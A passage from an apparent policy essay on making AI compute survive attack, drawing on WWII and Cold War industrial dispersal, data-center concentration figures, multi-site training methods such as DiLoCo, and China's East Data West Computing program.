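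Such a hall would still gain computing power as chips became more efficient, but it would rank lower, and its protection would cost more per year of useful service. Spread over 30 years, the extra $12 billion per gigawatt estimated earlier comes to $0.4 billion a year, which is small compared with the $5.2 billion a year for $26 billion of equipment that lasts five years. If the hall suits only two five-year generations of equipment, the extra cost rises to $1.2 billion a year, and if it suits only one, to $2.4 billion.

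This favors burying facilities that don't need to keep up with the largest campuses. Even a generous estimate put the American armed forces' inference during the Iran campaign at fewer than 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 8 megawatts. Hall's cheapest project, an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker priced at $45 million, could probably hold them. The computing equipment would cost about $200 million.

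## Industrial dispersion against bombing, 1940s to 1950s

Burial can protect a small facility, but no government could put a whole industry underground, so in the 1940s and 1950s they relied more on distance. Germany and the Soviet Union moved factories during the Second World War, and the United States later paid companies to build new ones outside the cities that an atomic bomb might destroy.

### How Germany scattered its factories

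In *War against the Center*, the historian Peter Galison describes how German planners in the 1930s prepared for air raids by putting new aircraft plants in the countryside, far from the frontiers, and leaving space between the buildings. But a single plant could still hold a large share of an industry's output.

Ball bearings, which almost every machine with moving parts needs, were the extreme case. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the American government's study of the bombing's results. On August 17, 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the town, and its output in September was 35 percent of the earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not attack the town again for four months.

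Most of the machine tools had survived when the buildings around them collapsed, so Germany used the pause to move them to other sites. Manufacturers used up their stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to take other types. By August 1944 half of the Schweinfurt factory had moved, and by autumn bearing production was back to its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, said after the war that continuous attacks would have stopped arms production within four months. If he was right, dispersal succeeded largely because the pause in American raids gave Germany time to carry it out.

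German aircraft makers split their factories into hundreds of small sites, many of them in forest clearings. In February and March 1944, Allied bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet production kept rising. Other industries fared differently, according to figures from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey.

| Industry | Layout | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Split among hundreds of sites | 39,807 in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942 |
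| Tanks and armored vehicles | Expanded and dispersed before the heaviest raids | Wartime peak of 1,854 in December 1944 |
| Trucks | Three plants made most of them | By December 1944, about 35 percent of the early-1944 average |
| Synthetic oil | A few huge plants | From 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September 1944 |

Layout explains only part of the difference, because the Allies attacked oil much harder. They dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on the synthetic oil plant at Leuna alone, compared with about 12,000 tons on the ball-bearing industry. But oil plants were also much harder to disperse, because each was one large chemical system rather than a collection of separate machines like a bearing factory. Germany had not finished dispersing or burying its oil production when the war ended. An AI campus resembles both kinds of plant, since crews can move racks of chips fairly easily but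 not the power and cooling systems.

The scattered factories still relied on a small number of power stations, which Germany could not disperse. The Survey calculated that destroying 45 of them would have removed almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity. The Allies never made power stations a main target, partly because they wrongly believed that the German grid could make up for local losses.

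### What dispersal cost

Dispersal reduced aircraft production even when it worked. The Survey's best estimate, quoted in the blog post *allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015), was that Germany lost the production of 18,000 aircraft, about half to the destruction of airframe plants and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. The half lost to dispersal, about 9,000 aircraft, was equal to nearly a quarter of German production in 1944. The Survey still thought Germany would probably have lost at least as much by leaving the plants where they were.

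An attacker can therefore do considerable damage just by forcing the defender to spread out. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* lists plant dispersal among the most important effects of the bombing. Moving Daimler-Benz engine production underground in 1944 reduced output, according to *Reports on German Science and Industry* (1947).

Other causes also contributed a lot to the rise in aircraft production. The industry had entered the war with far more factory space and machinery than it used. Dispersal helped protect this spare capacity, but an industry already running at its limit would have had less in reserve. When Speer's ministry took over production in 1944, it replaced inefficient managers and cut the number of aircraft types, and it may have sacrificed quality and spare parts to raise the totals. Many of the extra aircraft probably never flew in combat, for lack of fuel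 and trained pilots.

Splitting up a factory also makes it more dependent on transport. Suppose an assembly hall needs parts from ten other sites, and each delivery has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time. The chance that all ten arrive is:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If heavy bombing of the railways cuts each delivery's chance of arriving to 80 percent, the hall has everything it needs only about 11 percent of the time.

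The Allies began bombing the German railways heavily in September 1944. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Component shipments were among the first to be disrupted, because they traveled in small lots that railway workers had to sort in the marshalling yards. The Survey concluded that the attack on transport had completely disorganized the economy. It did not single out the dispersed factories, but they depended on more deliveries than a factory that made everything in one place.

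### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

The Soviet Union moved its factories mainly to save them from the advancing German army. By official Soviet count, it evacuated 1,523 industrial enterprises in the second half of 1941, mostly by rail to the Volga region, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Production fell sharply while the machines were in transit, and aircraft output dropped by more than two thirds between September and November. Output then recovered, and the country built about 25,000 aircraft in 1942, up from about 16,000 in 1941.

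The Soviet evacuation of factories to the east relocated industry more than it dispersed it. Officials often merged several evacuated plants with one already there, and the tank works at Chelyabinsk grew so large that people called it Tankograd, or Tank City. These concentrations were fairly safe because Germany had no large force of long-range bombers, but an enemy with intercontinental missiles could reach them.

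A Soviet civil defense text later recommended spreading industry around the country, but *The Effects of Nuclear War* found little evidence that this became national policy. China went much further, building defense industries deep in the interior under its Third Front program from 1964.

### Steering new factories in America

American interest in dispersal came directly from studying the bombed cities. At Hiroshima, investigators from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that the major factories, which stood on the edge of the city, had escaped serious damage. In 1946 they recommended that the United States partly disperse its own centers of activity. *National security factors in industrial location*, a 1948 pamphlet from the National Security Resources Board, warned that dense groups of plants invited attack and that plants spaced apart would survive better.

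The advice became policy after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began in 1950. In his *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* of August 10, President Truman (1951) complained that companies were spending about $18 billion a year on new plants and equipment, mostly in areas that were already industrial. He wanted the policy to apply mainly to new and expanding industries, because breaking up existing centers could make the remedy "worse than the ill."

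The Board's booklet *Is Your Plant a Target?* set the spacing standard. New industrial areas were to be 10 to 20 miles from any densely populated or highly industrialized district, and the same distance from major military bases. They could be closer if hills or strong construction gave protection. They also had to be small enough and far enough apart not to become targets themselves. Preferably, they would have more than one transport link and source of power. Charles Wilson, who directed mobilization, said a man who had bombed German industry had convinced him that 10 or 20 miles was reasonably safe.

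The US government offered defense contracts, scarce building materials and emergency loans to private companies that chose suitable sites, but it did not order any of them to move. The most valuable incentive was probably the certificate of necessity, which let a company deduct the cost of a plant from its taxable profits over five years instead of the plant's normal life.

Suppose a $10 million plant would normally take 20 years to write off, and the company pays tax at 52 percent, the rate from 1952. The total saving is $5.2 million either way, but under the certificate it comes sooner. At 6 percent interest, the right to receive a dollar a year is worth $11.47 today if it lasts 20 years and $4.21 if it lasts five. The certificate is therefore worth, in millions of dollars:

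$$0.52 \times (2 \times 4.21 - 0.5 \times 11.47) \approx 1.4$$

That is 14 percent of the plant's cost, and less if the certificate covers only part of that cost. For a company that needed a new plant anyway, that amount could easily have made up for the inconvenience of a site farther from town.

To claim the benefit, a company had to show on a map that its site was far enough from the target zone. The Commerce Department explained the method in a 1952 guidebook, which Galison describes. Local planners marked every defense-related plant with more than 100 workers on its busiest shift. They then moved a four-mile circle, representing the area that an atomic bomb would destroy, across the map to find places where it enclosed 16,000 such workers or 200,000 residents. They connected the centers of these circles to outline the target zone. New plants were to be built more than ten miles outside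 it.

### The fight in Congress

Members of Congress from industrial states saw dispersal as a threat to local jobs. In July 1951 Representative Albert Rains of Alabama tried to force new defense plants into less populated inland areas, but a coalition from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes defeated him, according to TIME's *Spread Out*. When Truman issued his dispersal policy that August, Joe Martin of Massachusetts, the House Republican leader, accused him of defying the will of Congress.

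Truman's plan was milder than the one Congress had rejected. It told companies to look for sites within their "marketing areas," so a Boston manufacturer could stay near Boston. It also applied its conditions for aid only "to the greatest extent practicable," which gave officials plenty of room for exceptions, although TIME had described the conditions as a flat refusal of aid to plants that did not comply. At a meeting in September 1951, representatives from Alabama and Louisiana asked how dispersal would bring industry to their states. Officials assured the industrialists at the meeting that they had no plans for wholesale relocation.

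Senator Theodore Francis Green of Rhode Island objected on military grounds that compact industrial areas were easier to defend than scattered plants. This was a serious objection, since missile batteries for fifty small compute sites, for example, would be expensive. But Truman's policy was based on the assumption that a strong air attack could get through any defense, in which case keeping industry compact would mainly have made it easier to bomb.

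### Did the policy work?

By mid-1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief under the program, and by early 1956 federal officials had approved 58 local surveys of target zones. These numbers measure participation by companies and cities rather than any effect on where companies built factories, because a company could collect the tax benefit for a site it would have chosen anyway.

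The old concentrations of industry remained. In 1954 Ben Moreell, a retired admiral who ran a steel company, estimated that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy 75 percent of American steelmaking capacity. The steel industry's advisory council proposed dispersing a quarter of that capacity, at a cost of about $10 billion. A year later, Neil Hurley warned in *Chemical and Engineering News* that the United States had "many Schweinfurts." He claimed the Survey had shown that the Schweinfurt raids paralyzed German industry, but it had found nearly the opposite.

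Some cities considered stronger measures. A 1954 report for Milwaukee proposed banning new buildings in the urban core unless they replaced old ones. The report predicted that the Supreme Court would have to settle whether some of the measures were legal.

The policy's effect is hard to separate from ordinary suburban growth. Galison accepts that housing shortages, land prices, racial tension and access to transport were already driving people and businesses outward. He argues that defense policy added money and official approval, and made leaving the city a patriotic duty. Kenneth Jackson's *Crabgrass Frontier*, a standard history of the American suburb, names racial prejudice and cheap housing as the fundamental causes. The interstate highways pose the same problem, because President Eisenhower cited atomic war as one reason to build them, but they also had strong economic support.

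The ten-mile line offers a way to test the policy's effect, because ordinary suburban growth put many factories well inside it. Much of Route 128, the ring road where Boston's electronics companies settled, is only about ten miles from downtown and closer than that to the edge of the dense urban area. If the policy had strongly influenced companies, those with certificates should have built noticeably farther out than similar companies without them. Galison doesn't make that comparison. Most likely, the incentives moved some defense plants but had little effect on suburban growth, which much larger forces drove.

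### The hydrogen bomb and the missile

The spacing standard assumed a bomb of roughly the size used on Nagasaki, about 20 kilotons, which would wreck ordinary factories out to a little over a mile. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb of 15 megatons. By the cube-root rule, the radius of damage increased by a factor of:

$$\left(\frac{15{,}000}{20}\right)^{1/3} \approx 9$$

The new radius of destruction was about 11 miles, so a bomb that exploded at the edge of a target zone could destroy a factory just beyond the ten-mile limit. Moreell's map of the steel industry used circles with a radius of 25 miles. Fallout was also a danger. It contaminated about 7,000 square miles in the 1954 test, and a plant 20 miles from the explosion could survive the blast but be too radioactive to use.

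Planners could have offset more powerful bombs by spacing plants farther apart, but this would not have offset a much larger number of weapons. In 1951 the Soviet Union had perhaps a few dozen atomic bombs and was unlikely to use one on an isolated factory. By 1960 it had well over a thousand, and missiles that could reach any part of the United States were entering service. Distance then only forced the attacker to use a separate weapon for each plant, and a warhead could well cost less than the plant it destroyed. Congress had added support for geographic dispersal to the Defense Production Act in 1956, two years after the test that made the ten-mile limit obsolete.

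The old spacing is more than enough against conventional drones and missiles, because their warheads do most of their damage within tens of meters. But the surviving sites must still be able to work together.

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a communications network to survive a nuclear attack. In papers he began publishing in 1960, he counted a station as a survivor only if it was intact and still connected to the largest group of surviving stations. He found that about three links for every station would keep nearly 75 percent of the stations in service. By the same measure, an undamaged German assembly hall that could no longer get its parts would have counted as lost.

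## Spreading AI compute over many sites

Dispersal is more practical for AI compute than it was for aircraft engines, because data centers at different sites can exchange data over fiber in milliseconds, whereas scattered engine factories had to move parts by rail. Even so, AI companies have mostly built bigger campuses.

### How concentrated compute is

The five largest campuses, with 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, are all in the United States. Nobody publishes a national total, but a rough estimate is possible from the 15.7 gigawatts at the sites that Epoch AI tracks and their 45 percent share of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If compute is roughly proportional to power, American capacity is:

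$$\frac{15.7}{0.45} \times 0.72 \approx 25\ \text{GW}$$

The five campuses would then hold about 18 percent of it. The 45 percent figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent, so their share could be anywhere from about 12 to 30 percent.

Some developers are much more exposed than the country as a whole. Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates from June 2026, which include changes it expected by July 1, list two SpaceXAI sites, both in Memphis, with 80 percent of their combined compute at Colossus 2. The same estimates list 14 Google sites, and the largest has only 17 percent of their combined compute.

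### Why the number of sites is misleading

Suppose a country has 100 sites, but ten of them hold 80 percent of its chips. Each large site then has 8 percent of the total, and each of the other ninety has about 0.2 percent. The table compares this country with one that has 100 equal sites, assuming the attacker destroys the largest sites first.

| Sites destroyed | Compute left, equal sites | Compute left, unequal sites |
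|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 11% |

Economists measure the concentration of a market with a formula that works for data centers too. If $s_i$ is the share of compute at site $i$, the effective number of sites is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum s_i^2}$$

The effective number of sites is 100 when all 100 are equal in size, but only about 16 when ten are large and ninety are tiny. Splitting each of the ten large sites in two would raise it to about 31. Adding another ninety tiny sites would hardly change it.

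By the same formula, the 42 sites operating in the June list were equivalent to about 20 sites of equal size, and the seven largest held half of the compute. The list includes sites in China and Malaysia, so no single attacker would want to destroy all of them. Future campuses will be larger. According to Epoch AI, the five with the most planned capacity, due for completion in 2027 and 2028, would have a total of 9.1 gigawatts.

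A government that wants to protect its AI compute should therefore try to limit the share located at its largest sites. The number of new sites is a poor measure of how well the compute is protected.

### Inference divides easily

Inference moves easily from one site to another, and spreading it over more sites reduces the spare capacity needed to cover the loss of one. Five equal sites need 25 percent more capacity than users normally require, while fifty need only about 2 percent more.

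Some of that spare capacity already exists. Epoch AI estimates that these data centers use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If ten equal sites run at 70 percent and three are lost, the remaining seven could in principle take all the work, but they would have no room for a surge in demand.

Distance from a data center is a minor problem for most users. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, while a chatbot often takes seconds to finish an answer. Placing inference near users does make it faster and reduce bandwidth costs, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out.

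Research experiments and synthetic data generation can be split across sites almost as well. So can much of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, because the attempts are a form of inference. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect used computers scattered around the world to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why a training run is harder to split

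The usual way to divide a training run among sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes different training data. At each step, each site computes a proposed change to every weight. The sites average these changes and apply the result, so they all begin the next step with the same weights.

For a trillion-parameter model, the list takes up 2 terabytes, as much as the model itself. Two sites with a link of 1 terabit per second in each direction can exchange their lists in:

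$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{10^{12}\ \text{bits/s}} = 16\ \text{seconds}$$

If each step takes 10 seconds of computation and sites exchange lists after every step, they spend 16 of every 26 seconds waiting. If they exchange lists every 300 steps, they wait 16 seconds after every 50 minutes of computation, or about half a percent of the time. Sites can send data while they compute, but a 16-second transfer still takes longer than a 10-second step, so the developer needs either a faster link or less frequent exchanges.

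Chips within a site exchange data much more often than separate sites do, usually several times for each layer of the model, so each site needs enough chips to train a whole copy. That minimum is fairly low. A trillion-parameter model and the data structures used to train it take up about 16 terabytes, which just fits in the memory of 200 H100s. A site with a few thousand chips could contribute, though only a little to a run that uses a million.

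### Synchronous training over dedicated fiber

Companies that own their networks can buy a faster link. One pair of fibers can carry 25 terabits per second or more by using many colors of light at once, which cuts the exchange from 16 seconds to less than one second. Microsoft built its private network between Fairwater campuses for this kind of work.

The largest models trained across several sites have probably used this method. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes synchronous training on groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. OpenAI researchers said at the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that they had trained it in several data centers at once. Also in 2025, NVIDIA reported a test with a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, split between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. The split reduced training speed by about 4 percent.

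The distance between sites affects how well they are protected, but Google and OpenAI have not published it. Google's sites at Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln are within about 100 kilometers of one another. In the June estimates, they together had about 510,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Stargate Abilene. An attacker would have several targets instead of one, but a drone launched nearby could reach any of them.

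Companies are linking sites mainly because a single site can't always supply enough electricity. IFP, an American think tank, expected the largest clusters to need around five gigawatts by 2030 and to span multiple data centers.

Linking sites can also make a run more fragile. In the simplest version of synchronous training, every site waits for all the others before each step, so one missing site stops the whole run. If each of ten sites is available 99 percent of the time, all ten are available together only about 90 percent of the time:

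$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

When a group of chips fails, Google's software drops it and continues training on the rest after a pause of tens of seconds, at about 97 percent of full speed. The same approach could work when a whole site fails, if every site keeps a complete copy of the training state.

Splitting a training run across sites can greatly reduce the delay from losing one of them. If a developer loses its main cluster halfway through a 65-day run and has only a cluster a tenth of the size to fall back on, the run takes about ten months longer. If two equal sites share the run, losing one at the same point adds about a month.

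### Training with less communication

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known alternative in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without exchanging data with the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights, apply the average to the weights they started from, and begin the next round with identical copies. In the original experiments, eight groups exchanged data once every 500 steps and matched the quality of ordinary training, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

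This method can use much slower links. At 10 gigabits per second, exchanging 2 terabytes takes 1,600 seconds, and the 500 ten-second training steps between exchanges take 5,000 seconds. The chips would be computing 76 percent of the time. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 raises that to 93 percent. Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, which removes most of the remaining delay.

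The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average can be slightly worse than a model trained in the ordinary way. Charles and colleagues (2025) tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the loss of quality grew with the number of groups and shrank as the models got larger. The improvement with size may not continue up to a trillion parameters.

Two demonstrations from 2026 tested the approach over real long-distance networks. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Covenant-72B, by a group of the same name, used about 20 sets of eight GPUs that volunteers connected over the ordinary internet. The table compares both with the synchronous runs.

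| Run | Parameters | Sites | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Undisclosed | Several data centers, synchronous | About 7% of time, from all causes |
| NVIDIA test, 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centers, synchronous | About 4% of speed |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions, low communication | Under half a point on test scores |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | About 20 participants, low communication | About 6% of time |

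Decoupled DiLoCo is the more useful result for survivability, because when one group of chips fails, the others keep training. In a simulation with more than a million chips and frequent failures, the chips did useful work almost 90 percent of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with less than 30 percent with ordinary synchronous training. Random chip failures are much milder than a missile strike, but in both cases the software has to continue without the missing machines.

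Covenant-72B was large for a volunteer training run but tiny by the standards of a leading AI company. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Colossus 2 could do that in about 13 minutes if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. A state that wants to protect a frontier training run should therefore rely on the synchronous method for now and keep low-communication training as a fallback in case the fast links fail.

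### What separate sites still share

Dispersed sites can fail together if they depend on the same grid. In July 2024 a fault on one transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers, drawing some 1,500 megawatts, to switch to backup power at the same moment. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. Most of Texas runs on its own grid, which came within minutes of collapse during a winter storm in 2021.

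Herzinger describes an American military solicitation for cloud services that is meant to address this. Providers must keep data centers at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. AWS's zones, by comparison, are typically 60 miles or less apart. If "separate grids" means the main interconnected systems, the grid requirement is demanding, because the mainland United States has only three.

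Fiber routes also overlap. *InterTubes* (Durairajan et al., 2015) mapped long-distance cables in the United States and found that about 90 percent of the conduits carried cables for at least two of the providers studied. A company that leases lines from two providers may therefore lose both to a single explosion or digging accident, so it has to check the physical route of each cable.

Control software shared by many sites can fail at all of them at once. In June 2025 Google Cloud's systems copied a faulty policy change to every region within seconds, and the program that checks customers' requests crashed around the world. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If one of them runs twenty campuses with a single control system, a successful cyberattack on that system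 could stop all twenty.

Adding sites does not reduce the risk that a system they all depend on will fail. If that system has a 1 percent chance of failing in a crisis, the chance of losing every site is at least 1 percent, however many there are. Reducing this risk requires separate control systems, and local staff who can run a site when it is cut off from headquarters.

### The cost of smaller sites

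Chips cost about the same wherever the owner installs them, so splitting a campus mainly raises the price of land, buildings and utility works. These account for $12 billion of the $38 billion that a gigawatt costs. Engineers often describe the savings from size with an exponent: if a plant costs $C$, one with ten times the capacity costs $C \times 10^{a}$. With $a = 1$ there is no saving. Splitting one plant into ten smaller ones multiplies its cost by:

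$$10^{\,1-a}$$

Chemical plants have an exponent of about 0.6. A data center consists of many repeated units, so its exponent is probably closer to 1. At 0.9, splitting a gigawatt campus into ten sites would raise the $12 billion to about $15 billion, increasing the total cost by 8 percent. At 0.6, the total would rise by almost half. Nobody seems to have published the real exponent for AI campuses.

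Timing could matter more than construction costs. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million over its life. If ten such sites each opened three months late because the owner had to arrange ten permits and ten grid connections, the delays would cost $1.8 billion, or nearly 5 percent of the $38 billion. But smaller sites might open sooner, since a utility can often supply 100 megawatts long before it can supply a gigawatt, and the earlier opening would then offset part of the cost of dispersal.

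The owner also needs guards, spare parts and skilled technicians at every site. If a government has promised to limit its compute, having many small sites would make it harder for other countries to check whether it is keeping that promise.

### More places to steal from

The risk of theft grows quickly with the number of sites that hold a model. If each site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its weights to a thief, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site loses them is:

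$$1 - 0.99^{5} \approx 5\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

Fifty sites would probably do worse than this, because a company could spend less of its security budget on each one.

For inference, a developer can limit the risk of model theft by keeping its best model at a few well-guarded sites and running older or smaller models elsewhere. It has less choice in training, because data parallelism puts a complete copy of the unfinished model at every participating site, so the smallest site needs the same protection as the largest. This favors dividing a frontier training run among perhaps three to ten large sites and using the many smaller sites for inference and experiments.

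### Sites in allied countries

An American company could put some of its compute in an allied country, on a different grid and far from its other sites. This would give an attacker more sites to hit, but many allies are much closer to a likely attacker than Texas or Ohio is. The table shows rough distances alongside typical build times from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The build times run from project approval to running chips and exclude any delay from the Iran war.

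| Country | Build time (months) | Distance from a likely attacker |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | Dubai is about 150 km from Iran |
| United States | 24 | An ocean away from China and most of Russia |
| United Kingdom | 34 | London is about 1,400 km from Kaliningrad, in Russia |
| South Korea | 40 | Seoul is about 50 km from North Korea |
| Germany | 42 | Berlin is about 530 km from Kaliningrad |

The UAE is the fastest place to build but also one of the most exposed. War reduces its financial appeal, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a long war that delays construction by a year, raises the cost of everything except computing equipment by 20 percent and adds an annual insurance premium of 1 percent of the capital cost. Returns in the UAE would then be 7.8 percent below those in the United States. In a shorter war, the gap would be only 1.7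 percent. A company could reasonably accept either gap, and insurance would pay for its lost buildings, but a government would still be without the compute it needed during the war.

Distance also protects less than it seems to. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and used them to attack air bases thousands of kilometers from the front. Data centers in the American interior may be out of range of Iran's missiles, but an attacker could still launch drones at them from a truck parked nearby.

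Brookings, whose project on the subject has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, lists other risks of building abroad. Foreign intelligence services and insiders may find it easier to steal weights or tamper with systems. A host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. If a large part of America's compute ended up in one foreign country, that country could use it as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on chips made in Taiwan, but says AI data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated.

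Legal agreements can reduce some of these risks. Estonia keeps backups of important government data in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the servers protections similar to an embassy's. But a treaty can't protect servers from a missile strike, and Brookings makes the same point about any agreement with a host state.

Suppose a war gives an attacker a 5 percent chance of knocking out all compute in the home country and a 40 percent chance of knocking out the compute in an exposed ally. Moving a fifth of the home country's compute to the ally lowers the expected share that survives from 95 percent to:

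$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$$

But if the two losses are independent, the chance of losing everything falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. Placing compute in an allied country can therefore be good insurance against a disaster at home, even when the foreign site is more likely to be hit than the home site. For this to work, the foreign site has to be able to run on its own, with its own copy of a useful model and staff who can operate it without instructions from home.

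The copy could be an older model, which would keep most services going and be a smaller loss if someone stole its weights. A developer could keep frontier training at home and use the allied sites for inference, which has to be near foreign users anyway. Countries such as Canada, which are friendly and far from any likely attacker, could take on more sensitive work.

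## China's East Data West Computing program

China can put data centers a thousand kilometers from the sea within its own territory. Since 2022, its government has steered new ones inland through the East Data West Computing program, which sends data from the crowded coast to provinces with more land and cheaper power. The program resembles a dispersal plan on a map, but its planners wrote about electricity and poor provinces, and its rules pack data centers closely together within each region.

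### Eight hubs and ten clusters

On February 17, 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning body, and three other agencies approved eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters (Wang, 2022, *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity*). A hub is a whole region, and a cluster is the zone within it where companies are meant to build large data centers.

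An implementation plan of May 2021 set out the design, which has eight hubs. Four serve large populations: the Beijing region, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing in the southwest. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have renewable energy and suitable climates, and take work that can wait, such as offline analysis, storage and backup. Planners wanted video calls, remote medicine and AI inference to run in clusters with a one-way network latency of at most 20 milliseconds. High-frequency trading and connected cars would use small data centers inside cities, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. The plan did not mention AI training.

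Light covers about 200 kilometers of fiber per millisecond, so the 20-millisecond limit is loose:

$$20\ \text{ms} \times 200\ \text{km/ms} = 4{,}000\ \text{km}$$

Routers and indirect cable routes use up part of that allowance. Data takes about 10 milliseconds to travel from Guizhou's cluster at Gui'an to the Greater Bay Area, according to China's *Economic Daily* (2023), although light in a straight fiber would take less than four.

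A December 2023 directive set targets for the end of 2025. Hub regions were to receive at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity, and new data centers there were to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. The current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) extends the program, as Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*.

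The government's main tools are permits and money. Chinese authorities ration energy use through quotas, and the 2021 plan promised to help projects inside the clusters get them. In an August 2022 notice, Gansu's government told its towns not to offer land or tax breaks for new data centers outside the Qingyang cluster.

### Electricity, poor provinces and empty buildings

In 2022 the east had 80 percent of China's computing capacity and the west had 70 percent of its renewable energy, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, by Irene and Nick of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The NDRC argued that electricity could make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. Irene and Nick reply that operating costs are a small part of an AI data center's total cost. They cite an estimate that electricity is about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility, so halving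 the price of power would save 2.5 percent. Their objection is strong for data centers full of expensive AI chips but weaker for the storage servers that planners mostly had in mind in 2021.

Regional development was at least as important. The Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* traces the idea to Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, where Li Zhanshu, later Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed the Gui'an development zone in 2011. Groenewegen-Lau, in *Oceans of data lift all boats*, also interprets the program as a way to spread the digital economy inland. Wang Jiandong, an official at the State Information Center, told the China Securities Journal in 2022 that filling half-empty inland data centers was one of the program's starting points.

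The 2021 plan does not mention protection from physical attack. Its security section covers encryption, data leaks and network monitoring. Xi called in 2021 for "secure and controllable" digital infrastructure (quoted in Opalinski 2026, *« Données à l'Est, calcul à l'Ouest »*), but Chinese officials generally use that phrase to refer to hackers and dependence on foreign suppliers. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, has acknowledged that concentrating computing resources creates security challenges as well as efficiencies, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*.

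Some inland sites protect against data loss elsewhere. The 2021 plan assigns Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia to store backups for the whole country. Before the national program began, Tencent built a backup center in mountain tunnels at Gui'an and advertised it as concealed and protected. A backup in Guizhou would survive a missile strike on Shanghai even if its owner had planned only for a flood there.

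Foreign writers sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. The Jamestown Foundation calls the relocation "a strategic economic and geopolitical move," but it documents only energy and development reasons. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for an Estonian defense institute, suggests that the hubs might support joint military operations. His source is a Chinese military article about generative AI in combat, which does not show that the armed forces use the hubs.

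The lack of any mention of survivability in public documents would prove little by itself, because China kept its last great inland construction program secret for years. The program's layout is better evidence. Planners who feared an attack would be unlikely to have put a major cluster at Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that has long been a military garrison for the capital. They would also have had little reason to limit most western hubs to one cluster each. Some officials probably welcomed survivability as a side effect, but it doesn't seem to have shaped the program.

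### The Third Front

The earlier program, the Third Front, dates from 1964, when Mao Zedong decided that China's industry was too exposed as the United States escalated the war in Vietnam and relations with the Soviet Union collapsed. Planners treated the coast as the first front, the area behind it as the second, and the mountainous interior as the third. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1941, China tried to build its inland industrial base before any war started.

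By 1980 China had spent about 205 billion yuan on the Third Front, nearly 40 percent of its capital construction spending over those years, and had sent some four million workers to more than 1,100 large and medium-sized projects. Officials told builders to keep factories close to mountains, spread them out, hide them, and put some in caves. The Second Automobile Works in Hubei spread its plants along about 30 kilometers of valleys, so trucks had to carry parts between valleys before workers could assemble a vehicle.

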